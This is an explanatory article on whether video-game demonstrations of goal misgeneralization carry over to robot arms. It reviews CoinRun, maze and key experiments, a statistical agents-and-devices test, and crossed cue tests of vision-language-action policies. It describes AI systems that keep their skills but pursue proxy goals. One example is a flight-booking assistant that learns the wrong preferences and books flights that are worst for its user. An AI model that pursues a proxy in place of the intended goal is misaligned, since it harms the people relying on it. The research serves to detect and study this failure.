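# Do Game Demonstrations of Goal Misgeneralization Carry Over to Physical Robots?

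## The game experiments and what it would mean for them to carry over

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine-learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Researchers first demonstrated it in simple video games. In the best-known case, an agent (a program that acts in an environment) had learned to collect a coin at the end of each level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end of the level and dodged obstacles as well as before, but it mostly left the coin behind. Robots that handle objects or move through buildings learn by related methods, so they might fail in the same way. But their surroundings are messier and their movements less reliable than a game character's, which may make the failure rarer and certainly makes it harder to recognize.

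Researchers usually contrast goal misgeneralization with capability failure, in which a trained system loses its skill in a new situation and does nothing coherent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both. Its task was to cross a simulated 3D landscape full of obstacles and visit a set of coloured spheres in an order it did not know beforehand. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers later flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure. The goal misgeneralization appeared when they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent still avoided obstacles as well as before, but it followed the bot and kept incurring penalties. It scored far worse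 than random movement would have, even though the penalties were among its inputs. Both tests were out-of-distribution, meaning that their conditions differed from those of training, while conditions like those of training are called in-distribution.

Anyone who wants to fix such a system has to know which failure it has. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, imagine a policy that plans with two learned models, one that predicts what each action leads to and one that scores the results. A better prediction model makes the system less clumsy in new surroundings. But if the scoring model is wrong, the same improvement makes the system better at reaching the wrong goal. A robot's clumsiness may therefore be hiding goal misgeneralization that will appear as its motor skills improve, or clumsiness may be its only failure.

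### How game agents and robots learn

A policy is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. A game agent's policy takes in the screen image and outputs a button press, while a robot policy takes in camera images, often with readings of the robot's joint positions, and outputs movements.

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts, the environment returns a numerical reward after each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's network to increase the expected total reward. The standard objective, set out in the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones.

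In imitation learning, the policy learns without a reward, by reproducing the actions in recorded demonstrations, often made by a person who steers the robot by remote control. The simplest form is behavioural cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats as ordinary supervised learning. A network is trained on pairs of situation and action to predict the action from the situation. The method assumes that the demonstrator acted well and that the recordings reveal the right action for each situation. A textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), compares cloning with the other main branch, inverse reinforcement learning, which first works out a reward that would explain the demonstrations. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, points out that cloning has practical advantages over reinforcement learning on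 real hardware, because nobody has to design a reward and the robot has less need to explore by trial and error.

The most prominent product of this approach is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy built on a vision-language model already trained on a large stock of images and text. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs motor commands. Training typically maximizes log π(a | o, ℓ), the log-probability that the policy π gives to the demonstrated stretch of actions a, given the observation o and the instruction ℓ (*RL²-VLA*, 2026). This quantity doesn't depend on why the network finds the right action probable. *Teach and Grow* (2026) traces this line of work back to RT-1 and RT-2, two Google models that showed what large-scale behavioural cloning could do, and notes that developers have since begun to add reinforcement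 learning.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen, not to study goal misgeneralization. A character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. A collision with either kills the character, and the coin gives the only reward. A program generates each level from a number, so the number of possible levels is practically endless. The game is simple enough that existing algorithms can learn near-optimal play on all levels, given enough training. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) later included CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of 16 computer-generated games made for the same kind of research.

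The coin always lay in the same direction, so "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" called for the same actions in every training level. This did not matter for that research, but it meant that an agent's success in training was consistent with having learned either goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used this overlap in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents by reinforcement learning on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin lay at a random spot that the character could reach. The agents generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

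The right-hand end had become a proxy, a feature or outcome that coincided with the intended goal in training but may not do so later. The researchers counted an agent that died or got stuck as a capability failure, and one that missed the coin but still reached the end as goal misgeneralization. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues also show a clear capability failure in the same game, caused only by a change in the contrast of the images.

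The coin still influenced the agents, but much less than the right-hand end of the level did. A character that runs to the right will bump into some randomly placed coins by accident, so the raw number of coins collected is weak evidence of whether an agent was seeking them. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would pick up a coin that was invisible to it, which gives the score of a policy that ignores coins. Even agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline would predict.

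Shah and colleagues ran their own version and got a slightly different result. They averaged over ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes for each trained agent, and the agents earned nearly identical rewards whether the coin was visible or not. This suggests that the agents collected coins only by accident. The disagreement is not surprising, because the two groups used different training algorithms and different networks (only DeepMind's had a memory), and one counted misses while the other averaged reward. Still, "the agent ignores the coin" is an approximation. An agent can follow a proxy to varying degrees, and only a baseline such as the comparison with an invisible coin shows how closely. The same will hold for a robot that reaches for the wrong object on some trials and the right one on others.

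Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to move right or to go to the tall wall that closes every level. In training, moving right always led to the wall, so the researchers built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going, which favours "move right". But the critic, a second part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training, gave its highest values just before the wall, so the two parts had learned different proxies for the coin.

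### Cheese, gems and keys

The first maze experiment repeats the CoinRun result in another setting. In the original Procgen game, a mouse looks for cheese placed at random in a maze. Langosco and colleagues changed the training levels so that the cheese was always in the top right corner, then tested the mouse on mazes with the cheese placed at random. The mouse still went to the top right corner. The experimenters deliberately created this link between cheese and corner, whereas the link between coin and direction in CoinRun came with the game. Researchers have since studied what the networks of such mice contain.

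In their second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so its position gave no clue to the goal. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent could follow either the colour or the shape of its training goal, but not both. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases, excluding mazes where the path to the gem led through the line. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about six percentage points. Langosco and colleagues note that this counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent was supposed to collect lines, and nothing in the training indicated whether colour or shape was the intended goal.

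The gem result has also been re-examined more closely than the others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. They reproduced the preference for the yellow gem over the red line, but when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

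The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red grid or the green one, and either works perfectly in training. An agent that relies on the green grid will treat a green line as the goal and barely respond to a red one. Which grid an agent uses can vary with the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the selection of training levels. This account is incomplete, since an agent's preference between a green and a red line explained only a little over half of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line (an R² of 0.56). Still, "agents prefer colour to shape" overstates what the original experiment found.

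In a later study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape influenced agents more than colour did, at least in the small mazes they used. They trained the agents to reach objects in three colours and four shapes, giving some agents one goal and others two goals in succession. They then tested each agent on every possible pair from a wider set of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a single score for that agent and used the scores to predict which object in a pair the agent would reach first more often. The predictions were correct for about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Training did not require this consistency, because the reward never depended on a choice between two unfamiliar objects.

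Across the maze studies, the stable finding seems to be that many agents still pursue some goal competently out of distribution. Which goal they pursue depends on the network, the image format, the order of training and sometimes luck, so no one can use the game results to predict what a given robot will do.

In the remaining experiment, keys and chests, an agent learned to pursue a means as if it were an end. The agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a fine strategy, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. This failure appeared even though the proxy, collecting keys, was less closely linked to the goal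 of opening chests than in CoinRun or the cheese maze, where proxy and goal coincided in every training level.

### What the failure requires

Langosco and colleagues consider two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be diverse enough for the system to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but stop correlating with it later.

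Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues found that agents need diverse training levels to generalize. In almost every Procgen game, agents trained on a small set of levels did well on those levels and much worse on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. The researchers also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels. These agents got through the first several and looked competent, but when the levels came in random order, it was clear they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. An agent like that cannot misgeneralize its goal, because it has only memorized moves and has no general skill to apply toward a wrong goal when those moves stop working.

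The condition about proxies follows from the set-up. A policy that earns high reward in training must be doing something that correlates with reward there. If it then competently does the wrong thing elsewhere, that behavior must have been a good proxy for reward in training but not in the new setting.

Langosco and colleagues are clear that a system can meet both conditions and still learn the intended goal. In their view, the outcome depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm. They expect the policy to learn a proxy if the proxy rests on simpler features than the goal does, as "move right" does, or if the policy encounters the proxy more often in training, as it encounters keys more often than opened chests.

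They also call the two conditions weak, arguing that nearly every real problem needs diverse training and that complex environments are full of proxies. The claim about proxies is easy to accept for robots, since demonstrations recorded in one kitchen, on one table, by one operator contain many accidental regularities. The claim about diverse training is less certain. A robot may not get the diverse training its task needs, and if it learned from a narrow set of recordings, it may lack the robust skill that goal misgeneralization presupposes. It would then fail because it can't do the task well, not because it competently pursues the wrong goal.

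### Why the games were easy to read

Anyone who watches the CoinRun agent jump over a coin and keep running has little doubt about what went wrong. That judgment is reliable because of several features of the set-up, most of which robots lack.

A Procgen agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel image drawn by a program, with no glare, motion blur or hand in front of the lens, so poor perception is not the first explanation when it passes the coin. Even so, there was a perception problem in the second maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the image to 64 by 64 pixels made the line invisible about half of the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. An agent can hardly prefer a line that is missing from its image. When they redrew the objects to remove this difference, the agent still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The result held, but the flaw had at first gone unnoticed,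 even in a very simple visual world.

The controls are also simple. Procgen offers 15 discrete actions, of which only four do anything in the maze. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, so if the mouse ends up in the top right corner, it is because of the actions the policy chose and not a physical error such as a slipped grip.

The game agents also have a wide margin of skill. In the simplified maze, a trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, while an agent that moved at random took 96. With a gap this large, an experimenter can quickly tell competent behavior from random movement in most episodes, and an agent that loses a moderate amount of skill out of distribution is still competent.

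Trials take very little time in the games, which run at thousands of steps per second on a single processor core. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues averaged 10,000 episodes for each point on their CoinRun curves. The researchers who re-examined the gem maze were able to train a hundred agents that differed only in their random seed, and so found that the seed matters. A physical arm works in real time, and somebody has to put the objects back after every attempt.

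Finally, the experimenters had one proxy in mind before they started. They knew that the coin lay at the right-hand end and the cheese in the top right corner, so they knew what to change and what behaviour to look for. Even then, they needed the permeable wall to distinguish two versions of the proxy. A large robot dataset contains dozens of candidate proxies, and an experimenter who removes one correlation may leave in place the one the robot relies on.

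Each of these advantages rules out a rival explanation. A robot arm told to pick up the red cup might grip the blue one for any of three reasons that look much the same on video. It may be following a proxy, such as the place on the table where the target usually stood. It may have misjudged the colour in poor light, or it may have aimed at the red cup and drifted.

### Four things that could carry over

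In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about an early version of the work, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) hoped that their toy demonstrations would be a starting point for research in "more complex and realistic environments". Whether the results carry over to such environments is several questions, which can have different answers.

In the most literal sense, the trained agent itself could carry over. Roboticists use the term sim-to-real transfer for running a simulator-trained policy on a physical robot. This makes no sense for the CoinRun agent, whose network takes a small game image as input and outputs a button press. But many walking and navigating robots do use policies trained in simulators, and a policy that learned a proxy in simulation could keep it on the physical robot. For these robots the question is practical, though policies also lose skill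 in the move to the real world, which complicates it.

The experimental design, however, does not require a game. Experimenters let two features occur together in training, then separate them in the test to see which one the policy follows. A laboratory can do the same with a robot arm, a table and two differently coloured backgrounds. If the arm then competently carried out the wrong task, that would show that goal misgeneralization is possible in robots, which would be worth knowing. It would not show how common the failure is, because the laboratory would have created the link between the features itself, as the game experimenters did with the cheese.

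For people who will work next to robots, the most important question is how often the failure occurs in policies that nobody set up to fail, and the games provide the least evidence on it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were designed to display the failure and so give little information about how likely it is. They count the agent that followed the anti-expert among the exceptions, since they came across that behaviour in an existing system. CoinRun falls in between, because its designers put the coin at the right-hand end without meaning to mislead anyone, and later experimenters added only the test levels. That is probably the closest parallel to a robot dataset, where the people who record demonstrations create regularities without meaning to and nobody checks for them until something goes wrong.

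The causes and remedies may not carry over even if the failures look alike. The gem preference came largely from the way agents pick out a colour grid, and there is no particular reason to expect the same mechanism in a robot policy that starts from a pretrained vision-language model, which has biases of its own. If the causes differ, a remedy that works in games (above all, more varied training) may help robots less or cost far more. Research on games has not settled this because it has not extended to robots. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that one training objective rules out the failure in cases where the usual objective allows it, and tests the idea in grid worlds. Brown and Young describe their mazes as a deliberately controlled toy setting. The robot evidence comes mostly from researchers studying other questions, who write about "shortcut learning"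 or "counterfactual failure" and seldom mention goals.

### Goals without rewards

Most of the robot policies that researchers have examined for goal misgeneralization learned by imitation, but Langosco and colleagues define the failure for reinforcement learning. In their definition, a policy earns low reward in the new environment because it acts capably while appearing to optimize a different reward. Their formal version, a statistical test of whether behaviour looks goal-directed, needs a set of candidate rewards to compare. A policy that learned by imitation never had a reward, so on a strict reading the definition does not apply to it.

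Shah and colleagues wrote their definition to cover any learning system, so instead of a reward it uses a general scoring function that measures how well the model does on its training data. For a cloned policy, that function measures how closely the policy's actions match the demonstrated ones. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if it needs little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if an observer can view the behaviour as achieving that goal well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

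One of their illustrations has no neural network and comes close to imitation learning. A software assistant learns to book flights from a person's past bookings. It assumes that she weighs up cost, stops and night-time travel, and it looks for three weights that reproduce her choices. Her true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for flying at night, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. In both training examples she took a non-stop flight at night, and every alternative had a stop. Her dislike of stops is enough to explain both choices, so the examples hardly constrain the other two weights. The assistant settles on +1, −5 and +2, which reproduce every training choice but imply that she *likes* expensive flights at night. Given a new list, it books the worst flight by her own standards, because the training data fit more than one goal and it learned the wrong one.

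The same can happen to a VLA. Suppose every demonstration of one task took place in front of a green curtain and every demonstration of another in front of a grey one. A network that relies on the instruction and a network that relies on the curtain's colour would assign the same probability to the recorded actions, so training could not distinguish them. The written instruction does give observers an explicit statement of the intended goal in each trial, which CoinRun lacked. Shah and colleagues treat image classifier errors similarly, such as those of a program that labelled pictures as wolves because of the snow in them.

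This breadth has a drawback. Langosco and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly because it allows a formal separation of goals from capabilities, and they warn that the two are difficult to disentangle in supervised learning, which includes behavioural cloning. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and capability is also the part of the definition that is hardest to apply to robots. In CoinRun, an agent that can reach the end of the level can clearly also reach a coin halfway along. But when a robot arm picks up the wrong object in a rearranged scene, this counts as goal misgeneralization only if the arm could have picked up the right one there, which researchers have to demonstrate.

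## How to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill on a robot

Langosco and colleagues turned the distinction between goal misgeneralization and capability failure into a statistical test that works in a small grid world. The test is much harder to apply to a physical robot, so robot researchers rely on simpler evidence, such as which object the robot reaches for or what people see it do on video. That evidence can mislead, because a clumsy robot often fails before its goal is clear.

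### The agents-and-devices test

The test compares two explanations of a policy's behaviour. An agent chooses its actions to reach some goal, while a device follows a fixed rule that turns inputs into actions. Langosco and colleagues took this contrast from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. They apply it to a trajectory, written τ, which is the sequence of situations and actions in one episode. If an agent produced the trajectory, its probability is

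p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

Here R is a reward function, which stands for one goal the agent might have. The prior η_agt(R) is the weight that goal has before anyone looks at the behaviour, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with that goal would produce this trajectory. The sum runs over all candidate goals. The formula for a device has the same shape:

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

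Here d is one possible rule, η_dev(d) is its prior weight, and p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that the rule would produce the trajectory τ.

Under Definition 2.1 of "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning", a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the out-of-distribution test is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its test trajectories. The low reward means that the policy missed the intended goal, and the inequality means that it was probably pursuing some goal anyway. An observer can find out which one by updating the weight on each candidate goal R. The new weight η_agt(R | τ) is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R), so the goals that best predict the behaviour gain weight.

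Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20 by 20 grid in which any accessible square could be the goal. The devices could react only to what was directly ahead of them, such as a wall or an empty square. They then scripted four kinds of trajectory. The first two imitate the same policy, which heads for the goal's usual place whether or not the goal is still there. Of the other two, one imitates a policy that has memorized a single path, and the other imitates a policy that can reach the goal anywhere.

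| Trajectory | Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Takes the shortest path to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Takes the shortest path to the usual place, although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Moves at random from an unfamiliar start, unless it stumbles on the path it memorized | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
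| Robust | Takes the shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Because of the minus signs, a smaller number means a better explanation. The test correctly classified only the capability failure as a device. The misgeneralizing policy and the robust one both count as agents, so only the reward distinguishes them. These were clear cases, though, because the policies did not come from training and the capability failure was close to a pure random walk.

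### Why motor noise weakens the test

The margin was also much narrower for the capability failure, at 72 against 69, than for the other three kinds of trajectory. Both numbers are close to 50 × ln 4 ≈ 69.3, the value for 50 random moves in four directions. The two scores are close because both explanations allow for errors. Langosco and colleagues assume that a random action replaces the intended one with probability ε, and they average over every ε from 0 to 1. Without this allowance, a single wrong turn would rule out a goal. But an agent with ε near 1 moves almost at random, so it explains aimless behaviour nearly as well as a device does.

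An illustrative calculation shows how noise increases the number of steps needed to distinguish an agent with a known ε from a device that moves at random. Suppose that exactly one of the four directions leads towards the goal at every step. Without noise, each step multiplies the odds in favour of the agent by four, so four steps are enough to move from even odds to more than 100 to 1. At ε = 0.5, the agent still moves in the right direction 62.5% of the time, but it takes about 15 steps on average to reach odds of 100 to 1. At ε = 0.8, it takes about 85.

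Robot arms also make errors, because grips slip and joints lag behind their commands. If an arm aims at the wrong cup but moves badly enough, the test will classify it as a device, and the wrong goal will look like a lack of skill. The opposite can also happen, because a robot's errors are often systematic. An arm with a badly calibrated camera might reach five centimetres too far to the left every time, which looks like a consistent preference for whatever is there.

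Even without noise, the calculation would be difficult. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments. Their grid had at most a few hundred candidate goals and four possible moves, whereas a robot arm moves continuously and nobody has a complete list of the goals it might be pursuing in a kitchen.

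### Changes that make a different action correct

The choice of test helps distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides changes to a scene or instruction by whether they change the correct action. A nuisance change, such as rewording the instruction or recolouring a bowl, leaves the correct action the same. A counterfactual change, such as swapping the positions of two objects or naming a new target, makes a different action correct. In the paper's notation, a\*(s, ℓ) is the correct action for scene s and instruction ℓ, and a change to s′ and ℓ′ is counterfactual if a\*(s′, ℓ′) ≠ a\*(s, ℓ).

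A policy that follows a proxy can pass every nuisance test, because its old behaviour still works. The CoinRun agent did well on new levels as long as the coin stayed at the right-hand end. Passing a nuisance test shows that a policy's skill survives unfamiliar input, but reveals little about its goal. A counterfactual change can reveal the goal, but the robot may fail because it has never practised the movement required. The two kinds of test are most useful together. If a policy copes with new wording and new colours, and then smoothly carries out the old task when instructed to do a different one, a general loss of skill is unlikely to be the cause.

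Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, draw a similar line in a list of 22 kinds of change. They call a change "behavioral" if an expert would act differently after it. This category is broader than needed for studying goals. For example, a heavier carrot counts as a behavioral change because it calls for a different grip, but a robot that drops it has a problem with skill. Asking for the knife instead of the carrot when both are in view is more informative. Gao and colleagues tested changes of this kind, but they reported success rates, which don't show what the robots did when they failed.

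The crossed test is a more controlled version. Experimenters train a policy on two tasks, each paired with a planted cue, an irrelevant feature such as a camera angle or a background colour. They then give the instruction for one task together with the cue for the other. With T for the task and Z for the cue, *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) writes the training pairs as (T_A, Z_A) and (T_B, Z_B), and the test pairs as (T_A, Z_B) and (T_B, Z_A). The shortcut rate is the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the instructed one.

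The robot has practised both tasks, so it should not need an entirely new skill, but it has never practised task A with cue B. If the cue is a camera angle, the robot has to find A's object from a viewpoint it knows only from task B. In these trials, it will probably be better at the wrong task than the right one, even if it has no preference between them.

Moving an object slightly can also show whether an arm is aiming at it. An arm that replays a memorized movement looks purposeful but isn't aiming at anything. Chen and colleagues checked for this in simulation by replacing the object named in the instruction with another one and then moving the replacement by 10 cm. In all nine trials the arm picked up the replacement at its new position, so it was choosing the wrong object but was not replaying a memorized movement.

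A fault in a test can also look like a wrong goal. Chen and colleagues describe one in LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark they used. For some of the changed tasks, the released code gave the policy the old instruction but scored it on the new task. A policy that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed and appeared to be stuck on the old task. After correcting the fault, they ran a scripted controller that had the exact position of every object, and it completed 90 of 100 trials in one of the changed settings. π0.5, a VLA, succeeded in 11% of trials there. The script's success showed that the new instruction was reaching the controller and that the task was feasible, but not that π0.5 had the skill to do it.

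### Equal mistakes at unequal levels of skill

A robot's skill affects how often an observer sees it complete the wrong task. Suppose a robot picks the wrong target with probability p and has probability c of completing whichever task it picks. It does the correct task in (1 − p)c of the trials, does the wrong task in pc, and fails in the remaining 1 − c.

| Picks the wrong target | Completes the task | Correct task | Wrong task | Failure | Wrong share of completed trials |
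|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% | 85.5% | 5% | 90% |
| 90% | 30% | 3% | 27% | 70% | 90% |
| 50% | 60% with the wrong target, 10% with the right one | 5% | 30% | 65% | 86% |

The robots in the top two rows go for the wrong target equally often. On video, the skilled robot obviously has the wrong goal, while the clumsy one mostly seems unable to do anything. It is almost impossible to tell why they fail from their success rates alone, which are 9.5% and 3%.

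One correction is to leave out the trials the robot didn't complete. If the robot is equally skilled with both targets, c cancels out, and the share of completed trials with the wrong target equals p. For the clumsy robot, however, this discards 70% of the data.

In the bottom row, the robot still picks between the targets at random, but it is no longer equally skilled with both. It completes the task far more often with the one it has practised in this kind of scene. The wrong target therefore accounts for (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 86% of completed trials. An observer who looked only at those trials would conclude that the robot follows a strong proxy, even though it chooses at random. Crossed tests are vulnerable to this error because the robot has practised only one of the two tasks with the cue in front of it.

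Both problems largely disappear if the observer records the first object the robot reaches for or tries to grasp. Most of the difficult steps, such as lifting the object and placing it correctly, come later, so overall skill and differences in skill between the targets have little effect on the score. Every trial with a clear reach counts. In the illustration, scoring by first reach would give 90%, 90% and 50%, which are the true values of p.

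The reach still has to be accurate enough to show which target the robot was aiming for. If a shaky arm ends up nearer the other object in 10% of trials, a robot with p = 0.9 scores 82%, and a robot that always aims correctly scores 10%. Experimenters can reduce this error by placing the targets far apart. The score to compare against also depends on the number of targets. With two, a robot that ignores the instruction and chooses at random will pick the wrong one half the time, so a score of 50% is not evidence of a proxy.

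### Two policies that fail for different reasons

Gerigk and colleagues used a measure of this kind in a crossed test with a simulated robot arm. The policy had to pick up a bowl from one of two locations, and during training each task had its own camera angle. They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer the wrong location when it first closed.

A comparison of two VLAs, the small SmolVLA and the considerably larger π0, shows that policies with similar success rates can fail in different ways. When the two camera angles were furthest apart, SmolVLA succeeded in 10% of crossed trials and π0 in none. On the familiar combinations of task and angle, SmolVLA succeeded in 62% of trials and π0 in 70%. But their shortcut rates, the share of crossed trials in which they went for the wrong bowl, were 0% for SmolVLA and 99% for π0.

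These figures are averages over three training runs per model, with 80 crossed trials per run, so chance can't explain the difference. Fixing π0 would mainly mean getting it to follow the instruction instead of the camera angle, while fixing SmolVLA would mean improving how it handles the bowl from an unfamiliar viewpoint.

SmolVLA's result looks like a capability failure, but a shortcut rate of 0% does not by itself prove that a policy was targeting the right object. The rule applies only when the gripper closes, so a policy would score 0% whether it reached for the correct bowl and missed or moved its arm without attempting a grasp.

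The π0 result also does not establish that the robot kept its skills, which the definition of goal misgeneralization requires. The first grasp shows what the robot chose, but the shortcut rate does not measure whether π0 went on to finish the wrong task. It probably could have, given its 70% success rate on the familiar combinations. Its ability to do the instructed task from the unfamiliar angle is less certain, since it never succeeded there. By Shah and colleagues' standard of capability, one way to find out would be to give π0 a short period of extra training on the crossed combinations. π0 clearly followed the wrong cue, but until someone runs this test, it remains a likely, unproven case of goal misgeneralization in the strict sense.

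In their physical experiments, Gerigk and colleagues used a robot with two arms, one for each task, which made it easier to tell which task the robot was attempting. They counted a shortcut when the gripper for the wrong task closed to grasp the cup. This measure is less sensitive to motor noise than the distance to a bowl, because a small drift in the movement can't change which arm the robot uses.

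### Judging the behaviour from video

Judging a robot's behaviour at a single moment can miss hesitation or a change of course. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) had people score a recording of every trial. A trial scores 1 if the robot clearly ignores the instruction and does what the irrelevant cue suggests, and 0 if it tries to follow the instruction, whether or not it succeeds. It scores 0.5 if the behaviour is unclear, such as when the arm heads for a point midway between the two objects. The paper calls the average over all trials the "degree of shortcut learning".

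This separates the attempt from the outcome, as the first grasp does. Simulations by Xing and colleagues show the advantage over a success rate. When they made the training data more varied, policies stopped following the shortcut before starting to succeed at the right task, so the success rate stayed at zero for a while even though the policies' behaviour had changed.

However, the score has no category for a robot that does nothing coherent. An evaluator has to give such a trial either 0.5 or 0, and either way a capability failure affects a number that is supposed to describe goals. The average also hides the difference between mixed and unclear behaviour. A degree of 0.5 over ten trials could mean five clear shortcuts and five attempts at the intended task, or ten trials in which nobody could tell which goal the robot was pursuing. The method, as Xing and colleagues describe it, also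 includes no check on whether two evaluators would give the same score.

Chen and colleagues addressed both weaknesses. Their annotators compared each full trial with the original task, the newly requested task and the other tasks in the training data, then chose one of seven labels. The labels included exact and approximate versions of the original and requested behaviour, a switch to another known task, a mixture of several tasks, and collapse, where the robot fails without following any recognizable trajectory. Collapse is close to what other papers call capability failure, so both kinds of failure can be counted directly from the labels.

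One person labelled all 381 trials, and a second independently labelled 117 of them. The two agreed on 73.5% of the shared trials when using all seven labels, and on 90.6% when judging only whether the robot had fallen back on familiar behaviour. Cohen's κ corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.61 for the seven labels and 0.78 (95% interval 0.64 to 0.89) for the simpler question, so people can recognize familiar behaviour fairly reliably but are less consistent about its exact form.

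An automatic check mostly agreed with the human labels. For 99 trials that a person had labelled as the original task or another known one, Chen and colleagues searched for the expert demonstration with the most similar path. Its task matched the human label in 87 trials, or 83 with a different measure of similarity. The formal test similarly looks for the goal that best explains a trajectory, but here the candidates are a short list of recorded tasks, which makes the calculation feasible. Because even an aimless trajectory has a nearest neighbour, the check can support a judgment about which task the robot was doing but can't establish that it was doing any task at all.

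Judging the whole trajectory depends more on the robot's motor skill than judging the first grasp does. If a robot reaches for the wrong bowl and immediately knocks it over, the reach may still count as a choice under the gripper rule, but an annotator judging the whole trajectory may see only a failed attempt. But completing the wrong task is much stronger evidence that the robot has kept its skills. Ideally, a study would report both the first object the robot went for and how far it got afterwards.

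### How few trials there are

All these measures are less precise in physical experiments, where trials are slow and therefore few. Gao and colleagues ran 885 trials in their main study, but only five for each combination of 59 conditions and three models. Xing and colleagues ran 10 physical trials per condition, and Chen and colleagues ran between 10 and 40 on a UR5e, an industrial robot arm. Gerigk and colleagues ran 20 for each combination of instruction and cue, or 40 crossed trials per policy.

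So few trials can reveal only large differences. If a robot goes for the wrong object in 9 of 10 trials, an exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it never goes for the wrong object, the upper limit is 52% after five trials and 9% after 40. Leaving out failed attempts shrinks the sample further, since a robot that completes 30% of its tasks yields only about three usable results in ten trials.

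The number of trained policies also limits what an experiment can show. In the simulated camera-angle test, one variant of SmolVLA was trained three times on the same data. Its shortcut rate averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across the three runs. In the physical experiments, Gerigk and colleagues trained only one policy per condition, so more trials with the same policy would not show how much the result depends on the training run.

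## Robot experiments with a planted misleading cue

Several research groups have rebuilt the CoinRun design with robot arms. They pair each task in training with a planted cue, such as a camera angle or a tablecloth, then swap the cues in a crossed test. Many of the arms follow the cue, but how often depends heavily on the model. The arms also lose a good deal of skill in these tests.

### Why separate recordings make irrelevant details informative

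Such pairings usually result from the way people collect robot data. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of robot demonstrations, holds over a million episodes, but it consists of sub-datasets that different projects recorded independently. Within a sub-dataset the camera and surroundings hardly change, and most sub-datasets cover fewer than ten tasks. Xing and colleagues argue that this makes irrelevant details useful for prediction. A network can use the camera angle to identify the sub-dataset, and therefore the few tasks that are likely, without using the instruction.

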